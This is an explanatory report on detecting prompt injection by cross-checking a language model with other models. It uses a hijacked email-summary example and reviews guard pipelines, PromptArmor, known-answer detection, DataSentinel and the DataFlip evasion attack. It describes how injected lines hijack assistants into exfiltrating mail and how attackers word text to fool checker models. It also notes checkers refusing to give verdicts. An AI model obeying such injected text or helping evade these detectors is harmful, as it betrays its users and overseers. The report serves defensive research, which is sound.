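# Detecting prompt injection by checking one language model's output with other models

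## What is prompt injection, and what does it mean to cross-check a model?

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers now build email assistants, web browsers and coding tools around these models. The attacker's text can be in an email, a web page, a CV, a code repository or anything else the model reads. If the attack works, the assistant may give its user a false summary or use its tools to send private files to a stranger.

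One family of defences uses additional models to check the working model, which carries out the user's task. A checker is another model, or another run of the same model, used to detect that the working model was or would be hijacked. Cross-checking means raising an alarm based on how one or more checkers respond to the working model's input or output.

Willison (2022), a programmer, proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples that worked on OpenAI's GPT-3. (Willison later found that another Twitter user had used the term four months earlier.) People were already suggesting that a second prompt could detect the attack. Willison reproduced a reply in which Marco Buono added one sentence addressed to the detector to an input, and the detector then reported that no injection had taken place. This is still a problem,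 because a checker that reads the attacker's text is also a language model, and the text can manipulate it too.

### One stream of text

Willison's first example was a translation service. The developer writes an instruction to translate what follows into French, appends the customer's text, and sends both to the model as a single string. If the customer's text contains an instruction, the model may follow that one instead. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases in which a careless program pastes data such as a username into a database command and the database executes part of the username. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for a similar solution for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that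 this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the architectures of the time.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. A database engine processes commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older class of security flaw in which an outsider tricks a privileged program into using its privileges for them. He lists detection among current approaches, but expects any of them to reduce the risk without removing it.

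Developers now mark each stretch of text with a role tag, which records whether it came from the developer (the "system" role), the user, a tool such as an email reader, or the model's own earlier reasoning. The model is then trained to rank developer instructions above user requests, and to treat tool output as information but never as instructions. However, it still receives all of this text together. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes inputs with quite different levels of trust sharing a single context memory, with only textual separators between them.

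In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well role tags determine which role several models assign to text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags, then trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect on those activations. The researchers then applied it to a short conversation about gardening, with every line placed inside user tags. The classifier still gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning, the same as under the correct tags.

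Only the developer controls the tags, but anyone can imitate a style. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that uses tools) leak data, Ye and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion of roles was weakest and 70% where it was strongest. This is a correlation, but their experiment on a related attack that uses forged reasoning also supports the link. They had a model reword the forgeries to remove the characteristic style while keeping the argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

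### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies these attacks by what the attacker controls. In a direct attack, the attacker can query the model and enters the hostile text themselves, as in Goodside's examples. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls a resource the model will read for its task, such as a document, web page or email, without interacting with the application directly. The victim of an indirect attack is usually the user, who made an innocent request.

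Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing Chat, among other systems. An attacker can leave the injected text on a public page and wait for a search to retrieve it, or email it to the victim. The harms they listed include an assistant that gives arbitrarily wrong summaries of other people's emails. Research has since moved toward indirect injection, which is the subject of 20 of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025. The other 17 concern direct injection. Some authors add a supply-chain variety, where the attacker plants text in training data or in a database that the model searches.

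Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, though it is often called by that name. A jailbreak aims to get past the model's own safety rules, typically because the user wants material that the model would refuse to write. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts, counts an attack as prompt injection only if trusted and untrusted text are joined in one prompt. NIST instead classifies jailbreaks as one kind of direct prompting attack. Jailbreaking and prompt injection do overlap, since many chat applications keep some of their safety rules in the developer's prompt, and text that overrides the prompt then also breaks those rules.

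The distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection matters when building a checker, because a detector trained on jailbreaks learns to detect forbidden subjects and the tricks people use to disguise them. Willison's counterexample is an email asking the assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. The subject is not forbidden, and the same sentence would be a normal request if the user had written it. The email is an attack because someone else wrote it, and the model represents authorship poorly.

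### A summary in three bullet points

The running example in this report is an assistant whose user asks it to summarise an email in three bullet points. The email comes from a supplier and announces a price rise, a late delivery and a new contact person. It also contains a line instructing any assistant that reads it to leave out the price rise and give a telephone number for the reader to ring. The line may be in white text on a white background, so the user would not notice it even on opening the email. A hijacked assistant still returns three bullet points, but one gives the attacker's telephone number in place of the price rise.

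An assistant with more tools can do more damage. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes a January 2026 case in which a user asked Superhuman AI, an email product, to summarise recent mail. An injected email led the assistant to submit the contents of dozens of other messages, some of them financial, legal or medical, to a form the attacker controlled. The company treated the incident as high priority and issued a fix.

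Newer models are much harder to hijack. In a public challenge that Willison reported in June 2026, about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts by email to extract a secret from Fernando Irarrázaval's assistant, and none succeeded. The assistant ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with explicit rules against obeying emails. In July 2026, the testing firm Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a mode where a separate model reviews each action before it runs, and all of them failed. Willison was impressed by the first result and wanted more independent confirmation of the second. He still advises against systems in which one successful injection could do irreversible harm. If the working model already ignores crude attacks, a checker is useful for catching the rare attacks that the working model would still follow.

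A developer can put the check in three places. The first is the input, where the checker reads the supplier's email before the working model does and looks for instructions aimed at an assistant. An attack caught here has not yet had a chance to do harm. But business email is full of instructions, such as "please forward this to accounts", and the checker has to distinguish the few aimed at an assistant from the many meant for people. Checking the input also can't show whether the working model would have obeyed a suspicious instruction. And because the checker reads the full attack, the attack could affect it too.

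An output check runs after the working model has finished, but before the user sees the summary or a proposed action takes effect. An attempt to send mail to an unknown address is fairly easy to spot at this stage, and the unexpected telephone number might be too. The missing price rise is harder to spot because three bullet points about other matters look normal on their own. To notice the omission, the checker also has to read the email, which exposes it to the attacker's line.

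The remaining option is to compare summaries of the same email, either from two different models or from one model that summarises it twice, once with the suspicious line removed. The system would raise an alarm if the results differed by more than summaries ordinarily do. This method doesn't require asking a model whether an attack took place, but it can miss an attack that hijacks both summaries, because they may agree perfectly.

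### Counting catches and mistakes

Suppose a developer tests a checker on 100 emails that contain an attack and 900 harmless ones, with these results:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless emails | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the checker flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The miss rate is the share it lets through, one minus recall, here 10%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless emails that it flags: 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged emails that really are attacks. The checker raised 135 alarms and 90 were right, so precision is 67%. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

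F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.667 × 0.90 / (0.667 + 0.90) ≈ 0.77

Precision, and with it F1, depends heavily on how common attacks are. In this test, one email in ten was an attack. If the rate were one in a thousand, the same checker would catch 90 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 emails and raise 4,995 false alarms. Precision would drop below 2%, although recall and the false positive rate would stay the same. F1 scores therefore can't be compared between test sets with different proportions of attacks.

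Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, tested a range of detectors on 770 harmless messages from Singapore's public-service chatbots and 159 attacks. Their published percentages imply that PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, flagged 25 of the attacks and 37 of the harmless messages, while gemini-2.0-flash-lite, a light Google model prompted to act as a judge, flagged 138 attacks and 30 harmless messages. The two had similar false positive rates (4.8% and 3.9%), but PromptGuard missed 84% of the attacks and the Gemini judge missed 13%.

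On the same test, Amazon's commercial guardrail had a precision of 7% and a recall of 37%. Those rates work out to flagging 59 of the 159 attacks and 767 of the 770 harmless messages. Reversing all its verdicts would give a recall of 63% and a precision of 97%, so a mistake in configuration or scoring seems at least as likely as a product that bad.

Whether a checker has missed an attack depends on whether it checks the working model's input or its output. Suppose the supplier's email contains the hostile line, but the working model does not follow it. An input checker that raises no alert has missed an attack, but an output checker is correct to raise none because the summary is fine.

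The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal against the whole system. Suppose the working model alone would obey 20 of the 100 attacks, a success rate of 20%. If we then add the checker from the table and block everything it flags, only the 10 attacks it misses can succeed. If those 10 are a random sample of the attacks, the working model will obey about 2 of them, and the success rate will be about 2%. If it obeys all 10, the rate will be 10%. The success rate therefore depends on whether the two models fail on the same emails, as well as on the checker's miss rate. A system can also reach a success rate of zero by blocking all mail, which is why Wang and colleagues also measure usefulness and cost.

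All these numbers also depend on how the attacks were made. A static test set is a fixed list of attacks, written without regard to the defence being tested. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence, using knowledge of its design or repeated attempts. Le and colleagues generated their attacks by automated trial and error against the chatbots, not the detectors, so the detectors faced a static set. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed use automated search, while defenders still test mostly against hand-written templates. Willison, reviewing a study that had attacked twelve published defences adaptively, called static examples "an almost useless way to evaluate these defenses".

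An attacker can adapt an injection without access to the victim's inbox. The supplier in the example could subscribe to the same assistant, send the email to its own account, and reword the line until the telephone number appeared in the summary. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers will probably have to refine their attacks and the early failures can expose them. In this case the failures would be in the supplier's own account, where the assistant's vendor might see them but the victim could not.

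## How does a second model check the first model's answer?

The most direct way to cross-check an assistant is to have a second model read its answer before the user does. *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2025) calls this design a chain of agents. It also describes a design in which a coordinator model sorts each request before the working model receives it.

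### A guard behind the model or a coordinator in front

In the chain, the user's query goes to the working model, which writes a candidate answer. A guard model checks that answer for policy violations, signs of an attack and formatting errors, and the user receives only the checked version. The guard can also redact parts of the answer and remove emoji and control characters. One format rule requires three bullet points, so the guard can count them to catch a test attack that asks for a secret fourth.

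The hijacked summary of the supplier's email would pass these checks. It has three bullet points, reveals no secrets and mentions nothing forbidden. To catch it, the guard would have to flag a telephone number in the summary of an email that really does announce a new contact person. A developer could ban telephone numbers from summaries, but then the guard would also block the supplier's real one.

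The coordinator instead classifies the query before the working model runs. If it finds an attack, it returns a fixed refusal without running the working model. Otherwise, the query goes to the working model as usual. The coordinator is meant to treat quoted text, code and encoded strings in the query as untrusted, and to block attempts to pass the job to another agent.

How well this works depends on how the email arrives. If the user pastes it into the request, the coordinator reads the hidden line along with the rest and may flag it. If it does, the user gets a refusal instead of a summary and doesn't learn about the price rise or the late delivery. If the assistant fetches the email itself, the coordinator checks only the user's harmless request to summarise the latest email, and finishes before the attacker's line arrives.

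Hossain and colleagues also combine the two designs, with the coordinator in front of the working model and the guard behind it. The combination is no better than the chain for an email that the assistant fetches, because the coordinator never reads the email. The researchers leave indirect injection to further study. Both designs stopped every attack in their tests, but so did a simple filter with fixed rules, so the tests don't show that a second model was necessary.

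A more recent system, *MAS-Guard* (2026), fills this gap by checking events throughout the assistant's work. One checker looks for injections in the user's messages, and another in the results that tools return, which would include the fetched email. A third checks whether the user's intent supports an action that would change something, such as sending a message. The checkers relevant to an event run in parallel.

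### Rewriting the answer

The guard in a chain can rewrite an answer as well as pass or block it. *Prompt Injection Detection and Mitigation via AI Multi-Agent NLP Frameworks* (Gosmar, Dahl and Gosmar, 2025) describes a chain in which later models rewrite the first model's answer. The first model, Meta's Llama 2, answers the prompt with instructions to drop its safety filters, so that it behaves like a vulnerable assistant. The second, Llama 3.1, reviews the answer, neutralises any malicious instructions, adds a warning, and writes a note about what it found. The third, also Llama 3.1, uses the rewritten answer and the note to produce the final version.

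For the supplier's email, a reviewer that flagged the telephone number as suspicious could delete that bullet point, but it could not restore the missing mention of the price rise, because the answer it is reviewing doesn't include one.

Gosmar and colleagues tested the system on 500 attack prompts, written by OpenAI's o3-mini model. There were 50 prompts for each of ten types of attack, such as false claims of authority and emotional appeals. A fourth model, again Llama 3.1, then gave each of the three successive answers four scores between 0 and 1:

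- Injection Success Rate (ISR): how much of the injection got through and influenced the output.
- Policy Override Frequency (POF): how often the output broke policy because of the injection.
- Prompt Sanitization Rate (PSR): the share of detected injection attempts that the system neutralised.
- Compliance Consistency Score (CCS): how reliably the output kept to policy.

The Total Injection Vulnerability Score (TIVS) combines them:

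TIVS = (ISR × w₁ + POF × w₂ − PSR × w₃ − CCS × w₄) / (N × (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄))

Here N, the number of agents, was three, and all four weights were 0.25, so the formula reduces to (ISR + POF − PSR − CCS) / 12. The score can range from −0.167 (best) to +0.167 (worst).

The mean score, where lower is better, was −0.051 for the first model's answers, −0.068 after the second model and −0.093 after the third. Gosmar and colleagues report this as a 45.7% reduction in vulnerability. They added up the scores over all 500 prompts, which gave −25.31 for the first model and −46.62 for the third, and calculated 1 − 25.31/46.62. The result is not the share of attacks that the system stopped, and it isn't meaningful as a percentage because zero is just the point where the good and bad scores cancel. Measured from the best possible score instead, the reduction is 37%. The improvement covers about 13% of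 the scale.

Their worked example raises doubts about the scores. The prompt told the first model to ignore its security settings and reveal hidden text, and the model refused. The scoring model recorded that the injection had failed, but gave the refusal the worst mark on the other three measures, for a total of +0.083. The second model then replaced the refusal with an offer to help and a request for more context about "analyzing potential prompt injection markers". It had apparently treated its own instructions as a user's question. This answer scored −0.063, and the third model's similar answer scored −0.115.

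Gosmar and colleagues justify this ranking by saying that the first refusal didn't identify the attack or explain the problem in a structured note. But only the later models had instructions to write such notes. In this example, the score improved even though the answer got worse. The scoring model also comes from the same family as the models it scored, which Gosmar and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

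All 500 prompts were attacks, so the experiment can't show how often the reviewers would spoil a good answer. This is a serious omission because the system rewrites every answer. The system did worst on conflicting instructions and on prompts that combined a legitimate request with an injected one, which suggests that mixed inputs like the supplier's email are harder to handle.

### Removing the injected text

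A checker that reads the email before the working model does can preserve more of the user's task. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a general-purpose model as the checker, without special training. The checker decides whether each piece of outside text contains an injection and, if so, copies out the injected part. Ordinary code then deletes that part from the original, and the working model receives what is left.

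Models often change spacing or punctuation slightly when they copy text, so an exact search might not find the passage that the checker copied out. PromptArmor searches for the copied words in the same order, allowing any characters between them. If the search doesn't limit the number of those characters, the match could start at an earlier use of the first word, and PromptArmor would delete some of the real email as well.

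When everything works, the hidden line is removed from the supplier's email and the working model summarises the rest. The user learns about the price rise, the late delivery and the new contact person, whereas Hossain and colleagues' coordinator would have returned a refusal.

Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates agents for banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. It pairs ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals, for a total of 629 scenarios. They used four fixed attack templates, which open with phrases such as an order to ignore previous instructions or a heading that announces an important message. The working model was always GPT-4.1, and they varied the checker:

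| Checker | Clean texts flagged | Attacks missed | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | – | 54.53% | 64.27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.24% | 15.74% | 6.84% | 51.35% |
| GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.47% | 68.68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 0.00% | 72.02% |
| o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 0.08% | 76.35% |

The attack success rate here is a strict measure because it counts a scenario as a successful attack if any of the four templates works. With the three newer checkers, the agents also completed more of their users' tasks than with no defence, because the attacks no longer diverted them.

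Detection depends heavily on the quality of the checking model. GPT-3.5 could not interpret the term "prompt injection" and missed 60% of the attacks when its instructions did not define it. The smallest of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 63% of clean texts. When Shi and colleagues turned on its reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, it missed 76% of attacks instead. The version with 32 billion parameters made almost no errors in either mode.

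GPT-4.1 can protect itself. It fell for more than half of the attacks as the working model, but missed about one in 800 as the checker. One likely reason is that these attacks contain instructions for an assistant to carry out a task, but none for a checker to report that the text is clean. The checker is also instructed to look for this kind of text.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, found that newer models also follow injections they can detect. They had fifteen models carry out tasks on web pages that contained injections, and separately asked the same models whether the pages contained one. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the page in the separate test. This suggests that a second look by the same model is often useful, but 74% overstates the benefit because some of the models also flagged many harmless pages. Claude Haiku 4.5,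 for example, flagged about two thirds of them.

### Retests on other material

PromptArmor performed much worse when other researchers tested it. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight defences on a common platform. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the working model, PromptArmor reduced the attack success rate from 42% to 6%. But the agents' score on user tasks fell from 52% to 38%, whereas Shi and colleagues had found an improvement.

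The loss was far greater on AgentDyn, an extension of AgentDojo in which outside text can also contain helpful instructions. PromptArmor cut attack success from 40% to 1%, but the score on user tasks dropped from 56% to 6%. A checker that deletes useful instructions along with hostile ones would produce this pattern. Such a checker would also cause problems in business email, where a supplier may legitimately ask a customer to use a new order form.

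Geng and colleagues also tested PromptArmor on thirteen datasets of more general tasks, including question answering, summarisation and code. They had GPT-5 write injections to suit each document, with goals such as adding a phishing link, an advertisement or a false notice that the user's subscription had expired. PromptArmor reduced the average success rate only from 56% to 50%. On summaries of long government reports, the rate barely changed, from 85% to 84%. When the researchers wrapped the injections in a standard attack template, PromptArmor reduced the average by more, from 72% to 58%.

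So PromptArmor helped more when the attack contained wording typical of an injection. A line that asks for a telephone number in the style of the supplier's email has much less of that wording than AgentDojo's templates. A weaker checker could also explain part of the difference, since GPT-3.5 and the small Qwen models performed so badly in Shi and colleagues' tests.

The false positive rates below 1% don't seem to hold on the web either. Chen and colleagues tested sixteen models with one detection prompt on 9,175 pairs of pages. Each pair was a page with an injection and a copy without it, and most of the injections came from live websites. The model with the highest F1 score, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, flagged 14% to 15% of the clean pages. Its accuracy on HTML pages implies it missed about 3.5% of the attacks in them. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% of the clean HTML pages but missed about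 a fifth of the attacks.

These false-alarm rates add up when an assistant reads many texts for one task. If it reads ten clean texts and the errors are independent, a checker with the 0.56% rate that Shi and colleagues measured for GPT-4.1 would raise at least one false alarm in about 5% of tasks. At a rate of 14%, it would do so in nearly 80%. The clean pages in the test may be harder than average, since each is a copy of a page that attackers had chosen. The miss rates are probably too low, because Chen and colleagues kept a live page only if three models, voting twice each, flagged an injection in at least four of the six votes. This largely excludes attacks that most models miss.

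A checker may also refuse to give a verdict. Claude Fable 5.1 refused on 25% to 30% of the pages. Its false positive rate was 6.5% on the HTML pages it answered, but 23.6% on HTML pages if each refusal counts as an alarm. If a refusal counts as a pass, an attacker has a reason to write text that triggers one.

Chen and colleagues got much better results from a small detector with 0.8 billion parameters, trained on pairs from the same collection. On HTML pages, it had an F1 score of 98.3 and wrongly flagged 1.35% of the clean pages. So a checker doesn't need to be a large general model, at least when the attacks resemble those in its training data.

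### What the checker reads

These systems differ in when the check happens and also in what they give the checker to read. For the supplier's email, the main options are:

| The checker reads | It can notice | It is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | A fourth bullet point, a leaked password, a suspicious link | The attacker's telephone number, the missing price rise |
| The answer and the user's request | Also an action the user didn't ask for, such as sending an email | The same two changes, because both fit the request |
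| The answer, the request and the email | Also the hidden line and the missing price rise | A lie that contains no instruction, or a line that misleads the checker |

An answer-only check works best when few answers are valid. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) tested a method that raises an alarm if the answer isn't valid for the task. For instance, if the task is to label a message as spam or not spam, any other output is suspicious. With GPT-4 as the working model, this method missed 15% to 17% of attacks on classification tasks. For summarisation, it never raised an alarm, on either attacks or clean text, because almost any text could be a summary of something.

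A language model as the checker would do better than that rule in the crudest cases. It could detect that the single word "spam" is not a summary of a supplier's email, but it would still have no basis for rejecting the three bullet points in the example.

Showing the checker the user's request helps most when the attacker wants the assistant to take an action. If the user asked for a summary and the assistant proposes to forward the inbox to a stranger, the checker can detect the mismatch without reading the email. The third checker in MAS-Guard makes this kind of comparison, though it also considers the context in which the assistant is acting. Such a comparison would have had a good chance of stopping the Superhuman attack, since the user had asked only for a summary.

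The request is much less useful when the attacker wants a different answer to the same question. *SecInfer* (2025) describes a defence in which a judge model selects among several answers to the user's task. When the real and injected tasks were both to classify a text's sentiment, the defence only reduced the attack success rate from 90% to 79%. The attacker's answer was still a valid sentiment label, so the judge could easily select it. The altered summary has the same advantage because it contains the three bullet points the user asked for.

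The checker needs the email to detect the missing price rise. It has to look for omissions as well as verify that the email supports each bullet point. The attacker's telephone number would pass verification because it appears in the email, so the checker also has to recognise that the line with the number is addressed to the assistant and isn't part of the supplier's news.

*PromptSleuth* (2025) uses a checker that condenses the developer's instructions and the incoming text into short descriptions of what each asks for, then flags tasks in the text that are unrelated to the intended one. Condensing the text removes much of the wording that attackers use as a disguise. The method should work well if an email to be summarised contains a request to send out files. An instruction to leave one item out of the summary is harder to detect because it is closely related to summarising.

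If the checker reads the email, the attacker can write to it directly, as in Buono's 2022 example. The supplier could add a sentence claiming that the customer's security team has approved the notice. A checker that reads only the answer is harder to attack, because the attacker must first get the working model to include the message in its answer, but it is also less able to detect the altered summary.

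A more suspicious checker misses fewer attacks but rejects more clean texts. *Formalizing and Benchmarking* also tested the simplest full-text check, in which GPT-4 decided whether a text was safe to send to a chatbot. It missed none of the attacks, but it rejected between 15% and 93% of the clean texts, depending on the task (38% for summarisation). The AgentDojo results show that later models with better instructions raise far fewer false alarms, but the web results suggest that the trade-off remains.

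Some attacks would get past even a checker that reads everything and can't be manipulated. Geng and colleagues planted false information in documents that a model was using to answer factual questions. The attack succeeded 81% of the time without a defence and 82% with PromptArmor. The planted text needed no instruction, so the checker had nothing to remove. Someone impersonating the supplier could likewise leave out the hidden line and write that the accounts department has a new telephone number. The summary would be faithful to the email, and only a separate record of the supplier's real number would show that the new one was false.

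## Can comparing behaviour reveal an injection without asking for a verdict?

Most of the checkers described so far ask a model whether a text or an answer looks suspicious. Another approach is to give the suspect text to a model under controlled conditions and see whether the model does something it shouldn't. This way, the model never has to judge whether the text is an attack.

Comparing behaviour is useful when a model follows injections that it doesn't recognise. In Chen and colleagues' tests on web pages, Llama 3.1 8B failed to detect the injection and followed it on 19% of pages. On those pages, the model's behaviour would give a warning that asking it for a verdict would not.

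### Repeating a secret key

In known-answer detection, the system tells a detector model to repeat a secret key, such as seven random letters, and to ignore the text that follows. The system then attaches the suspect text and searches the detector's output for the key. If the key is missing, the detector has presumably followed an instruction in the text, so the system raises an alarm. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea to a 2022 post by Yohei Nakajima.

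Known-answer detection needs only one query per text, and it can work much better than asking a model directly whether the text contains injected instructions. When Liu and colleagues put that question to Mistral-7B, a small open model, it wrongly flagged between 89% and 100% of clean texts, depending on the task. Known-answer detection with an ordinary model wrongly flagged between 1% and 10%, but it missed up to 21% of attacks whose wording came from an automated search.

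The hidden line in the supplier's email would be difficult to detect this way. It only specifies what to include in a summary, and the detector is repeating a key rather than writing a summary, so it may repeat the key as usual. Even if it then added the attacker's telephone number, the system would count the email as clean because the key is there. An order to do something unrelated, such as write a poem, would be easier to detect because the detector might write the poem and omit the key.

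In a related check, the detection tools Vigil and Rebuff add a secret "canary word" to the developer's instructions and raise an alarm if it appears in an answer, which would suggest that the model has leaked those instructions. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) describes leaks that this check missed because the model revealed its instructions without the word, apparently not treating it as part of them. The check also can't detect an injection that alters a summary without leaking the instructions.

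### Training a detector to be easy to hijack

Known-answer detection works only if the detector follows injections, so a model that resists them makes a poor detector. Liu and colleagues tested two existing models trained to ignore injected instructions, one using StruQ and the other SecAlign. The StruQ model missed 99% of attacks optimised to evade detection, and the SecAlign model missed 95%.

When Liu and colleagues also used each detection model to do the real task, 5% and 4% of the missed attacks succeeded. A model can ignore an injection during the check but follow it during the task, because its response depends partly on the instruction that comes before the injection, and the instruction to repeat a key is different from the user's request.

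DataSentinel therefore trains the detector to be more vulnerable. Liu and colleagues describe the training as a game in which the attacker looks for a text that makes the working model carry out the injected task while the detector still repeats the key. The defender then adjusts the detector so that it fails to repeat the key when it reads such texts but still repeats it for clean ones.

Let K(x) be the detector's loss on the key when text x is attached. The loss is low when the detector is likely to repeat the key. Let T(x) be the working model's loss on the attacker's desired answer, which is low when the attack is likely to work. The training problem is then:

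min over detectors { average of max over attack texts [ −K(attack text) − α·T(attack text) ] + β × average K(clean text) }

The attacker maximises the expression in square brackets by making both losses small. The defender minimises the whole expression by raising K on attack texts and lowering it on clean ones. The weights α and β balance these goals, and both were 1 in the main experiments.

Solving this exactly would be very hard, so DataSentinel alternates between improving the attack and training the detector for three rounds. In each round, it picks one injected task and searches for a short string that makes the attack more effective when placed between the clean text and the injection. It then fine-tunes the detector on the resulting attacks and on clean texts. Training used 500 short summarisation tasks and took about three hours on one graphics card, which would cost about $0.90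 to rent.

Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel, the trained detector based on Mistral-7B, on seven language tasks, including spam detection, grammar correction and summarisation. They used each task both as the user's task and as the attacker's, and tried nine existing attack methods, producing 35,700 attacked texts. DataSentinel missed at most 7% of the attacks in any combination, and almost none in most combinations. It wrongly flagged one of the 700 clean texts. A version with about a billion parameters performed nearly as well and took 0.7 seconds per text.

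They also tested attacks designed to evade the detector. In the strongest, the attacker had full access to both models and knew the wording of the detection instruction, but not the key. The attacker optimised the text against many random keys, hoping it would work for the real one. Untrained known-answer detection missed between 18% and 93% of these attacks. DataSentinel missed at most 6% on six of the user tasks, but 87% when the user's task and the attacker's were both sentiment analysis.

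Liu and colleagues explain that when the two tasks are the same, the attacker can change the answer without adding any instruction. The optimised text only has to make a negative review look positive, so the detector has no injected instruction to follow and repeats the key. Section 2 describes a similar case, in which PromptArmor couldn't remove false information.

DataSentinel also has trouble with harmless instructions, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because it looks for any instruction in the text. The 700 clean texts were mostly sentences and short messages for language exercises, so they are weak evidence about false alarms on business email. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) also reports that DataSentinel performs worse on types of prompt it hasn't seen.

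### When following the injection produces the key

Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, argue that known-answer detection has a structural flaw. The method assumes that a detector won't output the key if it follows the injection, but an attacker can write an injection that tells the detector to output the key. The attacker doesn't need to know the key, because the detector can read it in the same prompt as the injected text.

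Their formal argument starts with what the detector should do when it reads an attacked text. It should ignore the instruction to repeat the key, and it should follow the injected instruction. It can then miss an attack in two ways:

- It follows the detection instruction despite the injection, and so repeats the key. The probability of this is ε₁.
- It follows the injected instruction, with probability ε₂, and the injected instruction produces the key.

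The total miss rate is:

miss rate = ε₁ + ε₂ × I

Here I is 1 if following the injected instruction produces the key and 0 if it doesn't. For ordinary attacks I is 0, so the miss rate is ε₁. An adaptive attacker can make I equal 1, which raises the miss rate to ε₁ + ε₂. If the detector always follows one instruction or the other, ε₁ and ε₂ add up to 1 and the detector misses every such attack. DataSentinel's training reduces ε₁ by making the detector more likely to follow injections, but this increases ε₂.

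Choudhary and colleagues based an attack called DataFlip on this argument. The attacker injects text instructing the model to repeat a key if the text comes after a request to do so, and otherwise to carry out the attacker's task. The attacker needs no automated search or access to the models' internals, but must know roughly how the detection instruction is worded.

They tested it on Liu and colleagues' own trained detector, with the same seven tasks. The detector caught only 1% to 13% of the attacks for six of the injected tasks, and 54% for summarisation, the task used in its training. The attacks also succeeded against newer working models. When the injected task was sentiment analysis, 89% of attempts both evaded the detector and made Claude 4 Sonnet give the answer the attacker wanted.

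Liu and colleagues had already tried an attack with a similar condition, and DataSentinel caught every instance. So a detector can learn to catch one version of the attack and still miss another that is worded differently. But DataFlip's attack text made up the whole input. This makes the attack stronger but also more conspicuous, and the miss rate might be lower for a line hidden in a real email.

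The claim that DataSentinel's training makes the detector worse than its untrained base has weaker support. The untrained Mistral-7B missed only 5% to 12% of DataFlip attacks, but it also flagged 79% to 100% of clean texts, and a detector that flags nearly everything will miss few attacks of any kind. These false positive rates are far above the 1% to 10% that Liu and colleagues reported for untrained known-answer detection, possibly because Choudhary and colleagues used a version of Mistral-7B that had not been trained to follow instructions.

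Choudhary and colleagues consider several repairs and expect none to remove the flaw. Training on DataFlip examples would help against those examples, but an attacker can express the same condition in endless other ways. Keeping the detection instruction secret wouldn't be enough, because the attacker could instead make the condition depend on the user's task and tell the model to behave normally whenever that task is absent. Testing every part of the text separately would take too much computation for long documents, and could still miss an attack with the condition built in.

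They recommend detectors that don't have to follow the injection, and suggest examining how a model processes the text internally. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested one version of this with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations while it processes a tool's output. Standard probes seemed accurate, but much of the difference they had learned came from the position and length of the test texts. On conversations without any injection, they raised false alarms 41% to 80% of the time.

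Kale and Vishwanath then added harmless versions of the same conversations to the training data, along with harmless text formatted like an injection. This cut false alarms on injection-free conversations to between 4% and 27% across six models. With the threshold set on normal traffic, the new probes caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had succeeded against the agent. Those results are for applications included in the training data. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but detection depended on the model and the threshold.

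### Repeating the task without the user's request

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the assistant's actions still depend on the user's request. It is based on the observation that a hijacked assistant's next action depends mainly on the injected text. If the action stays the same when the user's request is removed, the request probably wasn't the reason for it.

At each step, MELON runs the same model twice. The original run has the user's request, the assistant's earlier actions and all the tool results so far. The masked run has only the tool results and a neutral prompt asking the model to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. MELON stores the tool calls that the masked run proposes and compares them with those in the original run. If a call in the original run is similar enough to a stored one, MELON stops the assistant before the call takes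 effect.

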